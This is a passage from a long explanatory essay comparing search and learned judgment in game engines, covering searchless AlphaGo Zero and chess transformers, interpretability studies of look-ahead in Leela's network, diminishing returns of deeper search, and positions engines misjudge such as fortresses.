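Silver and colleagues tested this in Go with the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. They held a tournament between this program and its predecessors at five seconds a move, and added a player that always chose the network's most probable move without searching.

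| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable over so large a gap. Still, the network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs.

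The network alone was probably not superhuman. Lee Sedol won one game in five against AlphaGo Lee, which corresponds to a gap of 241 points and would put him at about 3,500 on this scale. His rating may be higher, because AlphaGo Lee had two hours per game in that match and would have been weaker at five seconds a move. On this estimate, the network alone was at least 440 points below him. But five games are very little evidence, and the tournament included no human players.

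### A chess network that imitates Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known searchless chess player, which they describe in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They wanted to know how much of Stockfish's search a network could learn to approximate in a single step. Their network is a transformer, the same design that language models use, in which every part of the input can draw on every other part.

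The team took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, for 50 milliseconds each. This gave them 15.3 billion evaluations of about 530 million positions, and would have kept a single processor busy for 24 years. Stockfish gives its scores in hundredths of a pawn, c, which the team converted into winning chances:

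win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. Given a position and one legal move, the network returns a probability for each of 128 equal bins that cover the range from 0 to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, uses the probabilities to calculate each move's average winning chance, and plays the move with the highest average.

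The largest version has 270 million parameters, about ten times as many as AlphaZero's network. It can't have played well by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 puzzles, in which the player must find every move of a single winning line. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

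They then held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, with 400 games between each pair of players.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, by policy | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, by value | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, by policy | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, by value | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
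| 270M transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The 270-million-parameter network was rated 412 points below Stockfish, the engine it was trained on. Making the network larger helped less and less. Versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters were rated 2025 and 2259, and the final doubling to 270 million added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that scale alone would close the gap.

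Puzzle results make the network look stronger than it is. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, but its rating from games was 171 points lower. A game contains many positions with no winning tactic, and one bad move in any of them can lose the game.

### Choosing by value is already a small search

A program playing by policy runs the network once on the current position and picks the move the network rates most probable. A program playing by value tries each legal move, evaluates the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. This is one-ply minimax, which Monroe and Chalmers describe as emulating a search of depth 1. Researchers usually call both methods searchless, but a program that plays by value examines about 30 later positions before it moves.

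The 270M network falls between the two. The program evaluates every legal move, but it gives the network only the current position and the name of the move, so the network must infer the move's effects.

The single ply added 215 points to AlphaZero's network and 126 to Leela's. One likely reason is that a blunder is easier to recognise once it is on the board and the opponent's reply is available. The two outputs are also trained on different targets, so some of the gain may not come from looking ahead.

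### What is left of "grandmaster level"

Ruoss and colleagues also let the 270M network play blitz on Lichess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Its rating against people was 2895, which the researchers call grandmaster level. Its rating against bots was only 2299.

They offer three possible explanations, the first of which concerns won positions. The team had recorded every forced mate as a winning chance of 100%, so the network rates a mate in three and a mate in five equally. It also has no record of its own earlier moves, so it can switch between winning plans without finishing the game. People often resign in such positions, but bots play on and sometimes avoid losing.

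Another possible explanation is that the two groups of players rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who reviewed the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than people do.

The team did not test these explanations against each other, but their results suggest that the rating scales differ a lot. Stockfish 16, given 1.5 seconds per move, was rated 2940 against bots. Against people, that is roughly a grandmaster's rating, but Stockfish is far stronger than any human. The network's 2299 against bots therefore doesn't mean that it plays like a person rated 2299.

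The 2895 rating also needs qualifying, because Stockfish, which does search, helped to finish games that the network was already winning. To keep the network from drifting, the program played Stockfish's choice among the network's five best moves whenever the network gave all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The program also had a rule for avoiding draws by repetition, because the network received only the current position and could not detect repetitions.

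Blitz also favors a searchless network, because it does the same computation however much time it has, while people play better with more time to think. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster" for these networks. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from ordinary tournaments, and that nobody has tested any of the networks at classical time controls, where games last for hours.

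In a long match, opponents could study the 270M network's mistakes, a problem Hsu saw in Deep Thought. After the first five moves, the network always plays the same move in the same position, and Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that regular opponents would learn to exploit this. "Grandmaster level" therefore means only that the network, with some help from Stockfish, reached a rating that grandmasters hold in online blitz.

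### Stronger networks since then

Monroe and Chalmers matched the 270M network with a thirtieth of the computation. Their transformer has about 240 million parameters and was trained on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself. For each pair of squares, it learns how a piece on one affects the other, so it can connect a bishop to the far end of a diagonal as easily as to the next square. In a smaller test network, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 57.4% to 59.3%, a bigger gain than Monroe and Chalmers would expect from doubling the network's size.

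*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) went further with a network that adjusts these connections to the position on the board. Both teams fixed the rating of the 270M network at 2299 and measured their own networks relative to it.

| Player | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Monroe and Chalmers's network, by policy | 2347 | 12.8 billion |
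| Monroe and Chalmers's network, by value | 2385 | 256 billion |
| Chessformer (2026), by policy | 2374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer (2026), by value | 2466 | 152 billion |

Most of the thirtyfold reduction in computation comes from playing by policy. The 270M network has to run once for each legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 runs, while a policy needs only one. A single run takes about 21 billion operations for the 270M network and 13 billion for theirs, a difference of only a factor of 1.7. One run of their network does as well as 20 runs of the 270M network.

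The 2026 network was rated 2466 when it chose moves by value, almost the same as the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues. The two ratings come from different tournaments, with margins of error of 36 and 16 points, but the 270M network has the same rating in both. A good enough network that evaluates each legal move once therefore seems to play about as well as AlphaZero's older network does with 400 simulations.

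All these networks learned by imitating a search, which differs slightly from learning to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues further trained the 2026 network's policy on games the network played against itself, without search at any stage. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.

The training mostly corrected near misses. In 390 of the positions that the original network got wrong, it had given the right move a probability below 5%. The two versions that the team examined still got all 390 wrong. A program that learns only from the moves it plays cannot learn much about a move it almost never tries. AlphaZero's training included noise to prevent this problem.

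For comparison, the team trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. The share of test puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest improvement in the study, but its rating in games fell by 258 Elo points. This is another reason to be cautious about judging searchless networks by their puzzle scores.

There is little evidence from games against strong human players. Apart from blitz games on Lichess, the only reported games Miłosz and colleagues know of are from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. That is too few games, against too weak an opponent, to establish grandmaster strength.

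None of these tests shows superhuman play without search, in chess or Go, at any time control. The closest result is the blitz rating of 2895, which some humans also reach. So networks playing without a search program have reached master strength in chess, and perhaps grandmaster strength in fast games.

That comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because their human opponents could look ahead. A grandmaster who had to choose each move at a glance would play much worse than usual and might well lose to the 2026 network, though nobody seems to have played such a match. The networks' judgment could therefore already be better than any human's, even though it doesn't make up for having no search.

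### Looking for look-ahead inside the network

So far, "without search" has meant that the program runs no search outside the network. The network itself might still calculate future moves while it processes a position. Researchers have looked for this in Leela's transformers, which are easier to study than most networks because they keep separate information about each square.

Several of the studies use the same network, which has 15 layers. It holds 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates them. Each layer includes attention heads, which move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands.

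Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suspected that the network might store future moves on their squares as well. To test this, they used activation patching, which finds out which activations matter by replacing them:

1. They run the network on a puzzle that it solves.
2. They change a small detail of the position, such as one piece, so that the network prefers a different move, and record the activations.
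3. They run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position.

If the right move now becomes much less probable, the original activations on that square contained information that the network was using.

In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Patching h4 in the middle layers had a large effect on whether the network chose the knight move, although no piece goes to h4 until two plies later. The same pattern held on average across 22,500 puzzles. Patching the square the player moves to on the third ply of the solution, in layer 10, cut the odds of the right first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it to about 37%.

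They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first, through a single number out of about 1.5 million like it in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero was enough to lower the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less.

A probe is a small, simple model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations must contain that information in a form that is easy to read. Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the square where the first move lands and trained it to predict where the third ply would land. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so most of the original probe's accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

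Patching shows that changing the information changes the network's move. Probing alone can't show this, because it can find information that the network never uses. Together, the two methods give good evidence that the network's choice depends on what it represents about a later move.

The 92% applies only to selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, which left about one in forty. Each has a single best line. Most involve an immediate recapture on the square of the first move, and the effects were weaker in those that don't. The figure does not measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, where it may not need to. The team also studied only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would.

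### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh ply, which is the player's own fourth move. The probe was much less accurate at that distance, though still more accurate than on a random network. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from the fifth and seventh plies. It seemed to respond to the pattern of squares in a sequence rather than to how far ahead the sequence was, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances.

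Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares lines. In 609 puzzles, two first moves were good and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the first move in one line made the network favour the other line, as expected. Disrupting the square of the third ply in that line often had the same effect. So the network's preference for one move depends partly on what could happen later if the other were played.

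In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by another method. They broke a newer Leela network's computation into simpler features and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. The network processed different moves in parallel, through largely separate pathways of features.

Lin and colleagues' main example also shows how unreliable this process can be. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence. Even a one-ply search that could recognise checkmate would have found the winning move.

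### When the network finds the right move and drops it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output.

A selection like that of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead seemed to work in both sets. Patching showed the same pattern as before, and a probe could still predict the third ply up to 79% of the time in the forgotten puzzles, against 90% in the solved ones. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

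Sandmann and colleagues suspected that training had biased the last layers toward safe play. To test this, they altered the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

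This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the problem. But the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the result doesn't show that the alteration only recovered answers the network had already found. Making the network favor riskier moves would help with puzzles in any case, because so many of them have sacrifices as their solutions.

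In real games, the whole network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 when it was stopped after the second-to-last layer, so the final layer added about 600 points. A preference for safety is sensible in most positions but harmful in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins.

The study also helps explain why playing by value works better than playing by policy. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A program could therefore have preferred the right move by making both moves and comparing the values. A full search does this and more. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the right move 93% of its visits on average.

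### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network can process many squares and several candidate moves at the same time, but any step that depends on the result of an earlier one has to come later in the network. A 15-layer network has room for only a short chain of such steps, however hard the position is. A search that runs the same network 400 times can use up to 6,000 layers, and it uses the results of earlier runs to choose which positions to examine next.

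This doesn't limit the network to 15 plies. One layer might deal with several plies at once, or the network might recognise a familiar sequence without working through it. Its accuracy falls as the mate gets further away. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the 2026 network's policy solves 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58% of mates in five. A mate in five takes nine plies, but the network chooses again after each reply, so it can find the whole line without representing all of it at the start.

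Adding layers helps only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, and those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The deepest network needed narrower layers to keep the parameter count the same, which may have cancelled out the benefit of its depth.

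Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly search is defined. The network represents moves that have not happened yet, uses them to choose its next move, and gives some weight to alternatives. Nobody has shown that it systematically constructs the later positions, evaluates them and passes the results back, as a search program does. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence seems to justify the term "look-ahead" but not "search".

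At least in Leela's transformers, then, play without the search program still isn't pure judgment. In some tactical positions, the network's immediate assessment already includes information about the moves to come, and it learned to make that assessment by imitating searches. The 566 points that 400 simulations added to Leela's policy measure only the value of looking further ahead than the network already does, so looking ahead may be worth more in total.

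## How much search is better judgment worth?

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, start from the idea that a program with perfect judgment would need no search, and one that could search exhaustively would need no judgment. Neither is feasible in an interesting game, so real programs use some of each, with more of one making up for less of the other.

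They drew this trade-off as a graph in which a curve joins the combinations of search and knowledge (their word for judgment) that give the same playing strength. The curve's slope shows how much extra search makes up for slightly worse judgment. They supported their version with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers, using a measure they called the "noisy oracle". In computer science, an oracle is a source that always answers correctly, so a noisy one is sometimes wrong.

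Published chess experiments seemed to contradict Junghanns and Schaeffer's model by suggesting that each extra ply added the same amount of strength however deep the program already searched. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that those results were misleading.

### What one more ply is worth

In the usual experiment, a program plays a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) give the classic result for chess in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, where the deeper copy scores roughly 80% of the points, a lead of 241 Elo. They believed that the gain shrinks with depth, but that chess programs searching up to nine plies made too many errors for the effect to show. The effect was already visible in Othello and checkers.

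The evidence on both sides was thin. Fierz (2003) calculated in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994* that the checkers matches, of 40 games each, were too short for their results to be statistically significant, though the conclusion seemed correct when he repeated the experiment. The chess matches were often even shorter. Belle played only 20 games at each pair of depths. A score of 80% in 20 games is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 98%, so the extra ply could have been worth anywhere from 90 to 600 rating points.

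In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) played 14,650 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6, with at least 1,050 in each match. The last column below leaves out draws.

| Depths in plies | Deeper version's score | Lead in Elo | Draws | Deeper version's share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 71.5% | 159 | 30.5% | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 72.5% | 169 | 35.5% | 85% |
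| 8 v 7 | 68.8% | 137 | 40.4% | 81% |
| 9 v 8 | 66.4% | 118 | 45.3% | 80% |
| 10 v 9 | 65.6% | 112 | 48.5% | 80% |
| 11 v 10 | 64.1% | 101 | 51.3% | 79% |
| 12 v 11 | 61.9% | 84 | 52.4% | 75% |

The twelfth ply of search was worth half as much as the seventh. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at greater depths, but not how fast its value fell.

Much of the decline comes from draws. The deeper version won about 80% of the games that had a winner at nearly every depth, but fewer games had a winner at greater depths, presumably because both versions made fewer losing mistakes. So the shrinking gain is partly a property of chess, in which a player can't do better than a draw against an opponent who makes no serious error.

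Deeper searches also keep producing different moves. Heinz describes an experiment in which the program Crafty switched to a new best move in about 15% to 17% of positions with each further ply from the 9th to the 14th, and the rate hardly declined. If those switches had stayed equally valuable, one might expect the gain per ply to stay steady too.

The value of searching one ply deeper depends on how well the engine evaluates positions. Guid and Bratko ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the diminishing returns from deeper search varied with the quality of the evaluation function and with how much the position favored one side. In an older experiment, the chess machine Hitech gained 195 Elo points per ply, while Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232. This difference would be expected if deeper search partly made up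 for missing knowledge, but the matches had only 16 games each, so it could easily be chance.

### Why deeper search can give worse answers

In 1980, Donald Beal used a simple mathematical model to try to prove the seemingly obvious claim that looking further ahead helps at least a little. Instead, as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount in *Search Versus Knowledge*, the values his model passed back from a minimax search were slightly less reliable than the evaluation function's own scores. Dana Nau confirmed the problem and called it pathology.

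A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose also that 62% of positions are won, the share that stays constant from one ply to the next, and that the evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at random.

A one-ply search calls a position lost only if both moves appear to leave the opponent winning. It can go wrong in three ways:

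| True situation | Share of positions | Chance that the search is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves lose | 38% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| One move wins | 47% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both moves win | 15% | 0.1² = 1% |

The weighted average error rate is 11.7%, so the program would have done better to evaluate the original position without searching. Repeating the calculation gives an error rate of 14.1% after two plies, 16.0% after three and 19.3% after four. Each new position is another chance to make a mistake, and in a lost position a single mistake is enough to make the search return a win.

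Real chess programs do improve with depth, so the model must leave something out. Beal, Nau, and Bratko and Gams all pointed to its assumption that neighbouring positions have unrelated values. In a real game, a player who is winning usually has several winning moves. In the extreme case where both moves from a position always have the same result, and won and lost positions are equally common, the error rate is still 10% after one ply. But it falls to 2.8% after two and 0.3% after four, because the program overlooks a win only if it misjudges both moves.

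Judea Pearl thought this could not be the whole answer, because a player can ruin most chess positions, even strong ones, with one bad move. His explanation was that games like chess are full of traps that end the game early. A search that reaches a trap gets a reliable result instead of an estimate, and a deeper search reaches more traps.

Sadikov and colleagues tested these explanations in a real endgame, king and rook against king. It has 28,056 distinct positions with Black to move, and a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate for each. They added random noise to these numbers to create an evaluation function whose quality they could control, then searched up to 32 plies.

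The endgame has both similar neighbouring positions and plenty of traps, since White can easily lose the rook. Yet the search often returned values no more accurate than the noisy scores it started from, and sometimes less accurate. This was because of a bias in White's search, which nearly always picks a score that is too optimistic. If three moves all lead to positions 10 moves from mate, and the noisy scores are 9, 10 and 11, it picks the 9.

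This harmed the play much less than the scores, because all the moves were overrated by a similar amount and their order hardly changed. When the team subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with search depth, provided that the evaluation function was reasonably accurate to begin with. At least in this endgame, then, part of the pathology came from measuring the accuracy of the scores instead of the ranking of the moves. A program needs to rank its moves correctly, and a search can improve the ranking while making the scores less accurate.

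### More searches with the same network

For a modern engine, the clearest measurements come from Braun, who gave one trained network increasing amounts of search. Its 6.3 million parameters stayed the same throughout, and so did its judgment. (Each search here is one simulation.)

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
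| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches added 798 points, and the next 99,900 added 795. Doubling the number of searches added about 140 points between 100 and 1,000 searches, but only about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000.

These ratings are approximate. Each comes from 100 games against a version of Stockfish 13 that could examine only a fixed number of positions. Braun used two such opponents, with different limits, at every search budget. The two resulting estimates differed by 128 points at 100 searches and by 4 at 100,000. The table gives the estimate from the more evenly matched opponent. With the other opponent, the last three gains would be 495, 245 and 179, a slower but still clear decline.

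Some of the decline also comes from running simulations in parallel to save time. The program ran 4 at once at the 10,000 level and 16 at the 100,000 level, so it chose many of them before it knew the results of the others. At 1,000 simulations, running 16 at once made a match about 11 times as fast and the program roughly 45 points weaker, a difference small enough to be chance. At 100 simulations, it made the program about 235 points weaker. A speedup from running simulations in parallel is therefore worth less than the same speedup from running each one faster, especially when the total number is small.

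### Replacing a large network with a small one

Braun also trained a network with about 470,000 parameters on positions and search results stored during the main training run. This small network used the same kind of search as the full one, so the two differed mainly in judgment. AlphaZero's matches at time odds are a worse test of how much search can make up for weaker judgment, because the opponents also searched differently.

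With 10,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2697. With 100,000, it reached 2873, close to the 2925 that the full network reached with 1,000. Against the same version of Stockfish, the small network scored 73% with 100,000 searches, and the full network scored 67% with 1,000. So at this level, the full network's better judgment was worth roughly 100 times as much search.

However, each search takes less computation with the small network. Braun measured this on an almost identical network of 474,000 parameters. In the time its larger teacher took for 64 searches, it could run 186, or 850 if only the networks' arithmetic is counted. Running a hundred times as many searches as the teacher would therefore take about 7.5 times as much arithmetic and 34 times as much computing time. Computing time falls less than arithmetic because a small network leaves much of a graphics processor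 idle, and the program still has to manage the search tree.

The extra search needed to make up for poor judgment also grows with playing strength. In the next table, the first row comes from the 474,000-parameter network, which played about evenly with its teacher when both used the same amount of arithmetic. The other rows use the final small network, with the full network's searches interpolated from Braun's ratings. The ranges reflect the difference between results against the two opponents.

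| Full network's searches | Small network's searches for similar strength | Ratio of searches | Ratio of arithmetic | Ratio of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 850 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| 330–560 | 10,000 | 18–31 | 1.4–2.3 | 6–11 |
| 780–1,600 | 100,000 | 62–129 | 5–10 | 21–44 |

The two networks needed the same amount of computation to reach the lowest level of play, but the small network needed at least five times as much as the full network to reach the highest. This is what one would expect if search has diminishing returns. The small network relies on more search to reach a given level, so each further improvement takes a larger increase in search than it does for the full network.

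Better judgment can also make search more valuable. A third small network, with 1.33 million parameters, was 176 points weaker than its teacher when both ran 25 searches and 258 points weaker when both ran 250, so the teacher gained more from the extra search. The final small network doesn't fit this pattern. Its deficit fell slightly, from 417 to 378 points, between 10,000 and 100,000 searches, when the full network had less left to gain.

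### Paying for judgment during training

Designers can use computation to train an engine before the game or to search during it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search substitute for each other in Hex. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and played them against one another. To study this trade-off, he varied the search of versions trained for the 9 × 9 board from 1 position to 512.

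For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search computation. In symbols, programs of equal strength lie along a curve on which

search × training^1.18 ≈ constant

because 10^1.18 is about 15. If a program needs 225 searches per move to reach some level, ten times the training reduces that to 15, and a hundred times the training reduces it to 1. There the exchange stops, since a program can't examine less than one position. This is the same kind of curve as Junghanns and Schaeffer's, with training computation in place of knowledge.

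Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off at such similar rates. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's judgment across all the positions that might arise.

The rate compares only proportions, so which option uses less compute in total depends on how many moves the program will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of Jones's data, reports that one of his networks uses about 4.12 million operations per position searched. Suppose that training such a network took 10^15 operations and that it needs to search 225 positions per move, which takes about 930 million operations. Ten times the training would take another 9 × 10^15 operations and save about 865 million per move, so the program would have to play roughly 10 million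 moves to make up the difference. The extra training is therefore worthwhile for an engine that millions of people use, but not for a single match.

The substitution was smooth over the range Jones tested. He looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight, and found none. But small-board Hex is an easy case. His best programs matched a perfect player on the 9 × 9 board, and training one to nearly that level took about three hours on a single graphics card. Each additional row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Nobody can train a network to perfect play in chess or Go.

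Later work has repeated part of this. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found strength grew with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, and that it also grew with network size. It credits the trade-off between training and search to Jones alone. The 15-to-10 figure therefore seems to rest on one game, and it would be unwise to apply it to chess.

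### Better programs and faster machines

Programmers can also make an engine stronger without a faster machine, and tests on old hardware show by how much. The 2020 post *measuring hardware overhang* reports the first of the tests that put Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. It covers 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower versions of Stockfish 8 and older engines. Each could examine only a limited number of positions, and the post converts those limits into the speeds of old computers. Stockfish needed about 68 million instructions a second to reach a rating of 2850, and a 100 MHz 486 processor could manage 70 million.

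Hsu estimated that Deep Blue did the work of up to 8 trillion instructions a second, more than 100,000 times as much as a 486. Both numbers are rough, and the test didn't run Stockfish on an actual 486. It also gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. Even if the true ratio were a hundred times smaller, better programming would have been worth a thousandfold increase in speed.

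*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post by the same author, reverses the test and compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast, which was worth 189 Elo points to Stockfish 3. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where versions of one program play each other. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 30% to 50% of the progress and better programs for the rest, at least in games of 30 seconds or less.

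These tests separate the effect of the program from that of the machine, but they don't separate judgment from search, because the programs differed in both evaluation and pruning. Some of the apparent gain from better judgment in such comparisons therefore comes from searching fewer useless positions.

The author also played a much older program, Rebel 6, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This result shows that Rebel is far weaker, but nobody can tell from it whether Rebel would need a thousand times as much computation to match Stockfish or a billion times as much.

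An engine with better judgment isn't always stronger on a slow machine. In the 2020 tests, Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, and Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the computation. That processor runs Leela's network so slowly that the program can search very little.

### When more search stops helping

In the rook endgame, search could not make up for judgment that was too poor. Sadikov and colleagues played out all 25,233 winnable positions, with White using the noisy evaluation function and Black defending perfectly. When the evaluation was typically off by a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly with no search. With moderate noise, White's play improved with depth and then levelled off, at a lower standard the noisier the evaluation was. When the noise was more than about three moves, White could not force mate within 50 moves,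 however deep the search.

No position in this endgame is more than 32 plies from mate, so a 32-ply search should have solved every one. It failed to solve some because the team had not built the program to recognise checkmate. The program could detect stalemate and the loss of its rook, but it had to rely on noisy scores even at the end of a winning line. An ordinary engine would recognise the mate. In most middlegame positions, though, checkmate is too far away for any search to reach, so an ordinary engine must also rely solely on its evaluation function at the end of a quiet line.

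Random noise is also easier for a search to overcome, because independent errors partly cancel when the search compares many positions. If an evaluation function makes the same mistake in every position of a certain kind, the errors don't cancel, and in some positions no practical search goes deep enough to correct them.

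## What does each kind of engine still misjudge?

A rating averages an engine's results over many games, so it can hide the kinds of positions that the engine consistently misjudges. Researchers have looked for these errors by studying individual positions and by training other programs to lead an engine into positions it misjudges.

### Fortresses and trapped pieces

In chess, a fortress is a defensive setup that the other side cannot break through, even with a large material advantage. The defender only has to move back and forth until the game ends in a draw.

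Monroe and Chalmers describe a championship game in which Leela, losing to Stockfish, built a fortress and drew. In one position, only a king move to g7 held the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored it +7 in its own favour, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate a score of +3 with a more than 99% chance of winning. Their own 240-million-parameter network, in a single evaluation, gave the king move a probability of 92.8% and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3%, a loss at 21.5% and a win at 2.2%.

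Stockfish's search could not look far enough ahead to find the draw. The fifty-move rule would eventually allow one, since a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. But that takes 100 plies, and the stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn. If pruning leaves an average of two moves to examine at each ply, a search of 11 billion positions reaches a depth of about 33 plies. Almost every line therefore ended with Stockfish still ahead in material and the defense unbroken. The search had to rely on the evaluation function to score these positions, and it scored them as winning for Stockfish.

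A search can miss any plan whose benefit comes beyond the search depth. Suppose a manoeuvre wins a rook after 40 plies and the search stops after 30. Unless the evaluation function already favours the position at ply 30, the first move of the manoeuvre scores no better than an aimless one.

Limited depth can't be the whole explanation for the fortress, because Monroe and Chalmers's network judged it correctly with no search. Stockfish also had a learned evaluation by then, but its NNUE network was much smaller. Training may matter too. A network that learns from game results can learn that a certain kind of position is still a draw 100 moves later. Stockfish's first networks learned from the scores of moderately deep searches, which probably made the same mistake about fortresses. Its newer networks learn from Leela's evaluations and may pick up some of this knowledge. Nobody seems to have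 tested whether size or training matters more.

In another game between the two engines, Leela advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped White's rook on b3. A trapped rook still counts as a rook in the material balance, though it can hardly take part in the game. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its score did not turn negative until several moves later, and Leela won.

Monroe and Chalmers's network gave the same pawn move, to b4, the highest probability, at 37%. It gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 54.1% chance of drawing, for an expected score of 67%. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn on b2, so that the trap no longer worked. Although White now had one fewer pawn, Black's expected score fell to 56% and the probability of the move to b4 fell to 4.8%. This is good evidence that the move's high probability depended on the trap.

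Monroe and Chalmers' third example is weaker. Nigel Short won a famous game against Jan Timman by walking his king up the board to join the attack, and their network chose all four of the king moves. But it chose each one separately, with the previous moves already on the board, and they give no Stockfish evaluation for comparison. They also picked all three positions to illustrate what their network does well. Stockfish wins more games against Leela than it loses, so positions like these can't be common enough to outweigh Stockfish's other advantages.

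### Plaskett's Puzzle

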